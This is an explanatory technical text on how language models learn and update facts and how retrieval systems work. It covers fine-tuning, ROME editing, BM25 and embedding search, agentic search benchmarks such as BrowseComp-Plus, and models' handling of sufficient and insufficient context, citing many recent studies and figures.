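Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of chosen examples, often questions paired with answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when those answers are new to the model. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and labeled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

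The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell linearly with the number learned. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on test questions when training stopped early, and 25.8% after it had learned every example. Its accuracy on facts that the original model had always got right fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between those two points. Stopping early avoids most of this harm, but largely because the model has not yet learned the new facts.

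To explain why new knowledge causes hallucinations, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that learning a new fact makes a model more likely to produce the words of the answer, even in unrelated contexts.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled. When the training repeated the same statement of each fact, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen. When it used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, the model answered 46% correctly. The improvement came from varying the wording of the later facts. Varied training on a fact did little to protect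 it if repetitive training on other facts followed.

Many of the lost facts had left traces. In the repetitive runs, the model could no longer answer any question about some facts, but it still gave statements of those facts most of the extra probability they had gained in training. Of its wrong answers about these facts, 69% contained content from a fact it had learned later. This looks more like failed recall than erasure, though O'Neill and colleagues call the evidence indirect.

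Supplying a fact in the context worked far better than training it into the weights. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, the original model scored 83% with the fact in its context, while the updated model scored about 46% from its weights after the varied training. The updates also made the model worse at using new facts in the context, lowering that score from 83% to 74%. Its average on a 100-question test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions dropped from 81% to 62%. The invented facts contradicted ordinary knowledge and the model was small, so real updates to a large model may do less harm.

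### Editing a fact directly

Knowledge editing tries to avoid such damage by changing only the weights that produce one fact. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. When the model reads "Eskerby", the layer receives a list of numbers *k*, the key, that represents the town. It multiplies *k* by a matrix of weights *W*, and the result carries information about Eskerby to later layers. To replace Lund with Holt, ROME first searches for an output *v* that makes the model name Holt as mayor. It then changes the matrix:

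*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *W k*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The first bracket is the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The rest of the added term equals 1 when the input is *k*, so the new matrix turns *k* into exactly *v*. It is close to zero for inputs unlike *k*. *C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to the layer's outputs for those keys as small as possible.

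This precision is also why implied facts often don't change with the edit. The edit applies when the model processes "Eskerby". A question that starts from Ana Holt produces a different key, so the model may still fail to name the office Holt holds. A question about the age of Eskerby's mayor may still return Lund's age. A test called RippleEdits checks whether an edit carries over to facts that follow from it, to questions that combine it with other facts, and to other names for the same subject. It also checks that facts that should stay the same do. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the test to two models that fill in words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Even after successful edits, the models scored only 33% and 50% on logically implied facts, though these figures are rough because they rest on nine and eight edits.

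Side effects also build up as edits accumulate. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), about 99% of edited facts survived 100 successive ROME edits, but success beyond the exact wording of the edit fell to between 84% and 90%. A newer method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) scored 67.3% on a Llama 3.1 model after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. Keeping a model current would take far more edits than these tests made. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) drew about 500,000 questions from six months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Editing methods performed poorly at this scale, and retrieval or ordinary continued fine-tuning could do better.

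The reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues named in 2023, affects both editing and training. A model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. The Oasis example, in which a model can name the club but not the band, is one case. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that the curse concerns only true inverses. "Every mayor is a politician" does not imply that every politician is a mayor, so a model that doesn't infer the second from the first is not making a mistake.

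*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traced these failures to word order. Its models had learned inverse relations, and training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 had weaker recall on reversed questions, which may be a milder form of the same problem. Berglund and colleagues noted that models can usually work out the reverse when the original statement is in the context, which gives retrieval an advantage.

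### The case for updatable weights

Developers can keep knowledge fairly fresh by releasing new models often. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, four months after its declared cutoff. If a developer kept to that delay and released a model with a new cutoff every six months, the newest model's knowledge would be between four and ten months old, which is recent enough for most slow-changing facts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates.

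Better training text also removes some of the failures above. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had models write study material from a set of documents and then trained them on it. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 66% on a set of hard questions drawn from Wikipedia, about four times the score from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), training on synthetic text made from a small collection produced over 80% of the improvement that retrieval did, and combining the two worked better than retrieval alone. Both methods require someone to choose the documents before users ask questions.

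The order of the training text can also matter. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) continued training Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in chronological order. The share of undated questions it answered with the current fact rose from 42% to 98%. This method targets stale knowledge because the model learns to prefer the latest of several versions, but ordinary web pages seldom have such clear dates.

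Sparse memory layers reduce forgetting by changing where a model stores new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. For each new fact, training changed only the 500 slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, then tested its older knowledge on Natural Questions. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

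The model in that experiment was built with memory slots. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) instead added them to an existing model with half a billion parameters, using consumer hardware. Replacing the old layers damaged the model, so they had to retrain it before teaching it anything new. It then learned from 1,000 trivia examples with less forgetting than under full fine-tuning. This is the most promising evidence that weights can take in separate facts safely. However, 1,000 is only one five-hundredth of the number of Wikidata questions from half a year, and both models were tiny by current standards.

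Test-time training lets some weights change while the model answers. In Feng, Luo and colleagues' *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), the model updates certain matrices as it reads, chunk by chunk, so they carry information from earlier text. The main aim is to handle long inputs. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) presents the technique as a remedy for models that overlook information in their context. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tested it on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which still found a hidden passkey over 90% of the time in texts eight times longer than those used in training. Test-time training may help models use the text they are given, but someone still has to find and supply that text.

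### What retraining cannot supply

Even a model retrained every month would lack this morning's election result, current train delays and the latest share prices. Delays and prices may change again before any training run could finish. A search engine can return such facts as soon as someone publishes them.

If a hospital fine-tuned a model on its patients' files, anyone with access to the model might be able to extract a file they have no right to see. Removing a file later would also be hard. O'Neill and colleagues cite work that recovered supposedly deleted facts from edited models, in some cases just by rephrasing the question. With retrieval, the hospital can limit each search to the files that the user is allowed to open, and it can delete a file from the collection.

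Training also discards the link between a fact and the page that stated it. A model can write a citation from memory, but it predicts the citation the way it predicts any other text, so the cited page may not exist. When a retriever or search tool supplies the page, the reader can open it, check its date and author, and compare it with the answer.

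## How retrieval finds text, and why it misses

Retrieval can supply a recent or private fact only if the system finds text that states it. Search software can't reread millions of pages for every question, so developers cut the documents into passages in advance and build an index, a data structure for looking up passages quickly.

### From documents to a prompt

Passages have to be fairly short, because the context has limited room. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used passages of up to 1,024 tokens and started a new one every 768 tokens. Neighboring passages therefore share 256 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage usually appears whole in the next.

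Keyword scoring ranks passages by the query words they contain. The standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s and adds up a contribution from each query word *t*:

score = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *bL*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in the passage, and *L* is the passage's length divided by the average passage length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If *n* of *N* passages contain the word, a common version of IDF is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)).

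Suppose a collection has a million passages, of which 200 contain "Eskerby", 5,000 contain "tramway" and 990,000 contain "the". The weights of these words are 8.5, 5.3 and 0.01. With a typical *k*₁ of 1.2, a passage of average length that contains "Eskerby" and "tramway" once each scores 13.8. One that mentions "tramway" ten times but never "Eskerby" scores 10.4, because each repetition adds less than the one before. *k*₁ controls how quickly repetitions lose value, and *b* controls how strongly the formula penalizes long passages. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) set *k*₁ to 25 and *b* to 1 for documents that averaged about 5,200 words, so repetition counted for much more and the length penalty applied in full.

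BM25 gives almost no credit to a passage that says "the streetcar line began service" when the query says "tramway opened". Embeddings can match the two. An embedding is a list of numbers, often between 1,000 and 4,000 of them, that represents a text as a direction in space. A neural network computes it. Developers train this network on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that matching texts end up pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

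cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator corrects for their magnitudes. With lists of just three numbers, a query at (1, 2, 0) has a similarity of 0.99 to a passage at (2, 3, 0) and 0.28 to one at (0, 1, 3).

Small changes in wording can decide whether BM25 or an embedding model works better. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from pandas, a Python library for data tables. The title of a proposed change contained the words "DOC" and "docs". BM25 ranked a documentation file first and the right code file eighth, while an embedding model ranked the right file first. When a language model reworded the title to describe the fault in the code's terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh.

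An exact embedding search compares the query with every passage. For 100 million passages, each embedded as 1,024 numbers, that takes about 100 billion multiplications per query. Approximate nearest-neighbor indexes skip most of these comparisons. One design groups the embeddings into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centers are closest to the query. Another links each embedding to its neighbors and follows the links toward the query. Either can miss the closest passage, for example when its embedding lies just inside a cluster that the search skipped.

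Many systems run a keyword search and an embedding search and then merge the two rankings. The two searches score passages on different scales, so reciprocal rank fusion merges the rankings using only each passage's position. A passage at position *r* in a list earns 1/(*k* + *r*) points, where *k* is a constant, usually 60, and its final score is the sum of its points from both lists.

| Passage | Keyword position | Embedding position | Points |
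|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the tramway's opening | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.03252 |
| History of the tramway | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 |
| List of tram fares | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.03200 |

The report ranks first in the merged list, although the history ranked first in the keyword list. Because 60 is large compared with the top positions, appearing in both lists matters more than ranking first in one. A passage at position 50 in both lists scores 0.0182, while a passage that is first in one list and missing from the other scores 0.0164.

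Xue and colleagues tested this kind of fusion on code search. They scored rankings with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant files are near the top of the first ten. Fusion scored 0.609, against 0.550 for embeddings alone and 0.507 for BM25. On 539 queries held out for a final test, fusion's lead over embeddings shrank to 0.019. BM25 beat embeddings on more than a fifth of the queries in the main sets, so choosing the better method for each query would have helped a lot. They built about 30 rules for making that choice, but the one they used in the final test did no better than fusing every time.

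Reranking scores the best candidates from the first search again with a slower method. A cross-encoder processes the query and a passage together, which is usually more accurate than comparing two embeddings computed separately. It can't score passages until the query arrives, so systems use it only on a short list. ColBERT, which needs less computation, stores a separate embedding for every token. It finds the best match in the passage for each query token, then adds up the match scores. Vuong and colleagues picked 300 passages using ordinary embeddings, reranked them with a ColBERT model and kept ten. They then reused the token matches to cut each passage down to its most relevant snippet.

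Finally, the software writes the selected text into the context, usually with titles or addresses, next to the question and the instructions. The answer can still get lost at this step. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test of research agents, the standard search tool returns only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appears only after that point in every document that contains it.

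### Recall and relevance

The usual measure of whether a search found what it should is recall at *k*, where *k* is now the number of results examined:

recall at *k* = relevant documents among the first *k* results / all relevant documents

If a question needs six pages and two of them are in the first five results, recall at 5 is 33%. A larger *k* can't lower recall, but it gives the model more text to read.

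A document can closely resemble a question without helping to answer it. If someone asks how old Eskerby's mayor was when the tramway opened, a forum post asking the same thing would match almost perfectly but contain no answer. The council biography of Holt would match poorly, even though the answer depends on it. BM25 and cosine similarity both measure resemblance, and training an embedding model on questions and answers only partly corrects this problem.

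For this reason, Chen and colleagues had people label the documents in their test. Evidence documents support some step of the answer, and gold documents contain the answer itself, though not necessarily word for word. For a question about how many papers an author has published, a web page listing seven papers is a gold document even if the number 7 doesn't appear on it.

### Searching in a loop

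In agentic search, the model chooses each new query after reading the results of the previous one. Those results normally stay in the context, so the new query can use names and terms that first appeared in them.

Each question in BrowseComp-Plus describes its answer through several obscure clues. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as a single BM25 query, the first 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents. With the same BM25 index, GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question, with five results each, and found 61.7%. It saw at most about 116 results, so nearly all of the improvement came from better queries. With an embedding model instead of BM25, the share found rose from 47.7% for a single query to 79.0% for GPT-5's searches.

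A single query fails here because the clues are spread across different pages. An agent can search for one clue at a time. It can also look up something it could not have named at the start, such as Holt's date of birth. If the tramway appears as a "light railway" in the first results, the agent can use that phrase in its next query.

These results depend on how much the model searches. Qwen3-32B, an open model, made fewer than one search per question on average and answered 10% correctly with the best embedding model. It answered 83% correctly when given the labeled documents, so it could use the evidence but rarely searched for it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 13% correctly with about two searches per question at its lowest reasoning setting, and 35% with about 24 at its highest.

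### How a search misses

A query may lack the words that would identify the right document. In code search, people often describe a fault without naming the function responsible. Xue and colleagues used a language model to generate likely function names, file names and error messages, and added them to the query. This raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 0.11 to 0.19 and put it ahead of embeddings on all four sets of Python queries, although the lead was statistically clear on only one. The same additions helped the embedding model much less. These public repositories may have been in the language model's training data, so the gain could be smaller on private code.

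An agent's queries can also leave out what it has already worked out. After a long search, its query may be only "date of birth council biography" because its earlier reasoning established whose date it needs. The retriever in *AgentIR* (2026) therefore embeds the agent's reasoning together with the query. The research model Tongyi DeepResearch scored 34.0% on BrowseComp-Plus with BM25, and Hsu and colleagues list 68.1% for it with AgentIR. Any good embedding model would produce some of that gain.

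Splitting can also separate a fact from the words that make it findable. Holt's biography might give the name once at the top and state two pages later that "the mayor's birthday is in March 1971". A passage that starts there names neither Holt nor Eskerby. Very short passages make this worse, so Vuong and colleagues search long passages, show the model only a snippet of each, and let it request the surrounding text. Allowing these requests and removing repeated snippets raised the Tongyi model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 70.8% to 80.1%. Very long passages are also a problem because embedding models cut off long inputs. On Django, a large Python project, embeddings of whole files scored 0.153 below BM25 in nDCG@10. After the files were split into 1,000-character pieces, embeddings scored 0.119 above BM25.

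Sometimes the right document isn't in the index. It may be newer than the index, behind a paywall or hard for software to copy. While building BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues discarded 137 of 1,142 questions because at least one page that a model had cited as evidence failed to download. The model had invented some of the web addresses, and in other cases the copying failed. When a document is missing, an embedding search gives no error message. It returns the nearest passages in the index, however far they are from the query, and the model has to detect that none of them contains the answer.

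Near-identical documents can cause a miss even when the right one is in the index and the query is precise. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) describes three statements about the cancer drug erlotinib that differ only in the year and phase of a trial and the measured dose (10, 20 or 50 nanomolar). Their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.97. Zahn and Chana built 40 such documents in ten groups of four, with an average similarity of 0.977 within each group. Embedding search ranked the right document first only 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the four at random.

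Their remedy is to store each fact as a "Knowledge Object", a record filed under its subject and the relation it describes, so that software can look it up exactly. For ordinary embedding search, they propose treating high similarity among the retrieved passages as a warning sign. If the average similarity is above 0.85, the system switches to matching exact terms. This method ranked the right document first every time in their small test and left results on a standard set of scientific claims unchanged.

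The 20% figure measures only which document came first. A system that gives the model five passages would probably include all four members of a group, and the model could then choose by year. On less similar facts about drugs, ordinary embedding search with five passages led to the right answer every time, even with 10,000 facts in the collection. The risk is greatest when a collection has hundreds of near-copies, such as successive versions of a contract, and the right one falls outside the results the model reads.

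### A mathematical limit on single embeddings

Most embedding systems represent each document as one list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the length of this list limits which sets of documents a search can return.

Suppose a retriever should be able to return any pair of documents from its collection, given a suitable query. Each pair then needs a query embedding that is closer to both of its documents than to all the others. If the right documents must win by a clear margin, the query embeddings for two different pairs can't be too close together. Only so many well-separated points fit on a sphere, just as only so many oranges fit in a crate, and the number that fit depends on how many dimensions the sphere has. For *n* documents, result sets of size *k* and embeddings of *d* numbers, the theorem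 states:

C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/*γ*)^*d*, and therefore *d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/*γ*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* documents. The required gap in cosine similarity between the worst right document and the best wrong one is 2*γ*. With *γ* at 0.1, which the researchers consider typical, a collection of a million documents needs at least this many numbers per embedding:

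| Documents in each result set | Minimum length of embedding |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 100 | 425 |
| 1,000 | 3,296 |

The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, and web-scale systems often use fewer than 1,000. The theorem alone doesn't prevent embeddings of these sizes from returning ten documents, but it matters for queries with hundreds of right answers. The theorem also depends on the margin. An older result shows that, without a margin, roughly 2*k* numbers are enough for a collection of any size, but only if the computer stores them with unlimited precision.

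Weller and colleagues then looked for a more realistic limit. They adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the right answers, with no language involved, which is the best case for any embedding model. Even so, embeddings needed 18 numbers to return every pair from 99 documents, compared with the theorem's minimum of about 4. Extending the trend suggests that embeddings of 1,024 numbers could handle every pair from about 4 million documents, and embeddings of 4,096 numbers about 250 million. These estimates are rough because the experiments stopped at 45 numbers. Users also ask for only a tiny share of all possible combinations.

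To test real models, the researchers built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what an invented person likes. The 1,000 queries are as simple as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", and each has exactly two right documents. These pairs all come from the same 46 documents and include almost every possible pairing.

| Retriever | Recall at 2 (%) | Recall at 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
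| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever, the best single-embedding model | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, with an embedding per token | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

These scores are far below what is mathematically possible. In a small version of the dataset with only the 46 relevant documents, 12 numbers per embedding are enough in principle, but the best model, with 4,096, reached a recall at 2 of only 54%. Training a model on similar examples barely improved its scores on the full dataset. Current embedding models are probably bad at encoding dozens of unrelated likes in one list of numbers, a weakness in how they learn that might be fixable.

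Weller and colleagues' comparison suggests that other kinds of retriever can avoid the limit. BM25 in effect gives each document a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, which is much longer than an embedding. ColBERT-style models use more than one embedding per document. But LIMIT suits keyword search unusually well because the queries repeat the documents' exact words. When the researchers replaced these words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by 89%, to below most of the embedding models, while Qwen3's fell by 39%. A model that reads the text itself avoids both problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents at once, answered all 1,000 queries correctly. A reranker could do the same in a larger collection, but only for documents that the first search had found.

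### Changing the retriever

On the live web, a better score may come from a better model, a better search engine or a page published the day before. BrowseComp-Plus separates the first two by fixing the documents. It has 830 questions and 100,195 web documents. People checked that the documents supported every clue, and Chen and colleagues added misleading pages that Google had returned for parts of each question. Any model can then search the same collection with any retriever. These are some of the original results:

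| Model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with Qwen3 embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 |

Every model did better with embeddings, and most made slightly fewer searches. Finding the documents was the main obstacle. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when it received all the labeled evidence, and the researchers attributed its remaining errors to faulty reasoning.

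Agents have since nearly solved the test. In November 2026, Vuong and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with their pipeline of long passages, reranking and snippets. But the test's collection is small. With the same pipeline, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% on a similar set of questions over 6 million Wikipedia articles and 68.4% on 57 questions over 553 million web documents. The questions differ, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by adding about 9.7 million web pages to their collection. For single queries, recall at 100 fell from 47.7% to 37.6% with Qwen3 embeddings. It rose from 4.7% to 8.0% with BM25, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of which words are rare.

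Switching search engines can change what a model reads on the live web while barely changing its accuracy. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), the same GPT-5.4 agent answered 100 hard questions with each of three commercial search services: Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. It got 25, 25 and 26 right, respectively. Before the agent opened any page, Brave's search results contained enough evidence for the right answer on 30 questions, compared with 16 each for Tavily and Firecrawl. Brave also returned far more text. More of the individual results from Tavily and Firecrawl contradicted the right answer than supported it.

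With only 100 questions, each true accuracy could be nine or ten points above or below the measured one. At least one of the three runs was right on 44 questions, which suggests that the services find different things. But the agent's answers vary between runs, so three runs with one service would also have produced at least one right answer on more than 26 questions. A user who receives three different answers still has to work out which is right.

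### Do agents need an embedding index?

Building an embedding index takes time and money, and developers have to update it whenever the documents change. Many coding agents instead use grep, a standard command that searches files for lines matching a pattern. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) reports that commercial assistants such as Claude Code and Gemini Code Assist mostly work this way. In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued over whether agents need embeddings for other kinds of search.

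Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the strongest case against embedding search in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a command line and the raw text of BrowseComp-Plus. It answered 80.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.0% when the same model used an embedding index. The command-line agent correctly answered 176 questions that the embedding agent missed, and missed 76 that the embedding agent got right. For 142 of those 176 questions, the embedding search had returned at least one gold document, and for 59 it had returned all of them.

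The advantage therefore came largely from how the agent could read documents after the search. An agent with grep can find a name inside a long document, read the lines around it and check whether a second clue appears nearby. The embedding agent used the benchmark's official search tool, which by default shows only the start of each document. Much of the 11-point gap may come from this difference, and an embedding agent could also read further if it had a tool for opening documents.

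Hsu and colleagues' results suggest the same for BM25. They tuned its settings, let the agent browse up to 1,000 results per query and added a tool for reading documents. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% it had reached with embeddings in the original setup. The 58.3% baseline is higher than the 55.9% reported above because Hsu and colleagues regraded the answers. But the share of evidence documents that GPT-5 saw in its results rose only from 61.7% to 62.7%. The gain therefore probably came more from reading more of each document than from finding additional ones.

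*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories. When search results went straight into the context, grep did better in all ten combinations of model and agent software. When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, embeddings did better in five of the ten. The software mattered about as much as the search method. Using grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in the researchers' own system and 76.7% in Claude Code. But the researchers' system started every question with 15 passages from an embedding search, so its grep scores did not depend on grep alone.

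Other evidence favors keeping embeddings. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% with Hsu and colleagues' BM25 agent and 94.9% with Vuong and colleagues' embedding search system. The index may explain only part of that gap, because Hsu and colleagues stopped each question after five minutes and the two studies graded answers differently. But a simpler system on the same embedding index reached 91.5%, so reranking and snippets are unlikely to explain the rest.

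The better method also depends on the material. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compared one keyword engine with one embedding index on several collections of 10,000 documents. Each search scored 1 if the first right result was at the top, 1/2 if it was second, and so on. Embeddings scored 0.91 and keywords 0.29 at matching plain-English descriptions to code, but keywords led by 0.82 to 0.61 on science questions. Xue and colleagues found only narrow gaps on code, but their queries came from programmers, who often mention the names that appear in the code. They also found that unfair comparisons had inflated the lead of embeddings in code search. Letting BM25 index whole files instead of fragments cut that lead from 0.121 to 0.034 on one set of queries.

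The search method may matter less than the model when an agent can rephrase its queries. Xue and colleagues gave a coding agent grep, a keyword index or an embedding index for 96 tasks. The share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points between the three methods. On 30 of the tasks, that share ranged from 3% to 30% across combinations of model and setup.

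Plain text search works less well as a collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the BrowseComp-Plus collection to 200,000 documents, the command-line agent's accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent made 122 tool calls per question. In a collection that large, a common word matches too many lines, and the agent runs out of steps before it reaches a useful page. Grep is a reasonable choice for a code repository or one person's files, but a collection of millions of documents needs an index that ranks results, which BM25 can provide without embeddings.

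## What models do with the text they are given

A search can return text that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage is highly relevant but only explains that the error appears when a server can't find a page, perhaps because the user mistyped the address. Another answers the question by placing room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

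### Relevant text and sufficient text

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. Text that is merely on topic, or is missing a needed fact, is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient. In the Eskerby example, the five passages that RAG fetched were relevant but insufficient, because they lacked Holt's date of birth.

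The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. The CERN story is generally considered a legend, yet the passage that tells it counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues wanted a test that software could apply while a system is running, before anyone has established the right answer. On 115 examples that people had labeled, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly 93% of the time. Checking whether the passages contain the known right answer, a common shortcut in research, agreed with the human labels only 81% of the time.

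Many published tests include questions that the supplied text doesn't contain enough information to answer. In FreshQA, where people chose the supporting pages, about 77% of the questions came with enough information. In MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to combine two to four facts, only about 45% did. A model may therefore score low on such a test because the passages lack the information it needs.

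The table shows how models answered the 115 labeled examples, in percent.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

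A model with insufficient context should usually decline to answer, but these models did so only 50% to 62% of the time. Claude's share of wrong answers rose from 3% to 37%. With so few examples, a gap of a few points between two models means little, but Claude's increase is far too large to be due to chance.

Models also declined to answer less often when given added text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions closed-book and 52% with retrieved text. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions closed-book and 66.1% with insufficient context. Part of that increase may arise because questions with insufficient context are probably harder than average. The count of answers gained and lost does not show when a model answers wrongly instead of declining.

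However, a model that declined whenever the context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. On larger tests, the leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think the models had mostly learned these answers in training, but that the text sometimes supplied a missing piece. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so answering required both the passages and knowledge from training.

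Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from two signals: whether the text was labelled sufficient to answer the question, and the language model's own confidence. Declining to answer when a wrong answer was likely raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10%. Training the language model itself to decline worked badly. After they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", it declined about 2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 12%.

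Agentic search is another option. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context.

### Misreading and distraction

A model can also fail when the text is sufficient. One FreshQA question is how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023, and the gold passage is a Wikipedia page with a table of allergens that the model has to count. If the model miscounts with only that page in its context, it has misread the page. If it answers nine from that page alone but eight when the context also includes a page from 2020, the older page has distracted it. Rerunning the question with only the gold passage therefore distinguishes the two failures. Removing other passages can prevent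 distraction, but fixing a misreading requires improving how the model reads the gold passage.

How often models misread a text depends heavily on the kind of answer they are looking for. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had GPT-4o write questions from web pages, then gave six models each question with the excerpt that contained its answer. GPT-4o correctly answered 99% of the questions about people's names and 86% of those about drug doses. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 correctly answered 92.5% of the questions about names but only 52% of those about Olympic records, which came from tables.

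### How well small models read

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reached a much bleaker conclusion about small models. The study used 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, which often requires facts from two articles. The search collection held 500,000 passages from about 2% of English Wikipedia. Each model first answered every question without any passages, and Pandey sorted the questions by whether it got them right. The model then answered again, either with passages from an ordinary embedding search or with an "oracle" passage that contained the answer. The main results cover the 756 questions for which the collection had such a passage.

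For the three larger Qwen2.5 models, the results in percent were:

| Model | Missed questions gained, ordinary search | Gained, oracle | Right answers lost, ordinary search | Lost, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 64.0 | 57.0 |
| 3B | 6.2 | 12.8 | 53.6 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 8.0 | 14.6 | 51.2 | 41.6 |

The 7-billion-parameter model had answered 18.5% of the questions correctly closed-book, so its net change in percentage points was:

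ordinary search: 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0

oracle passages: 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 11.9 − 7.7 = +4.2

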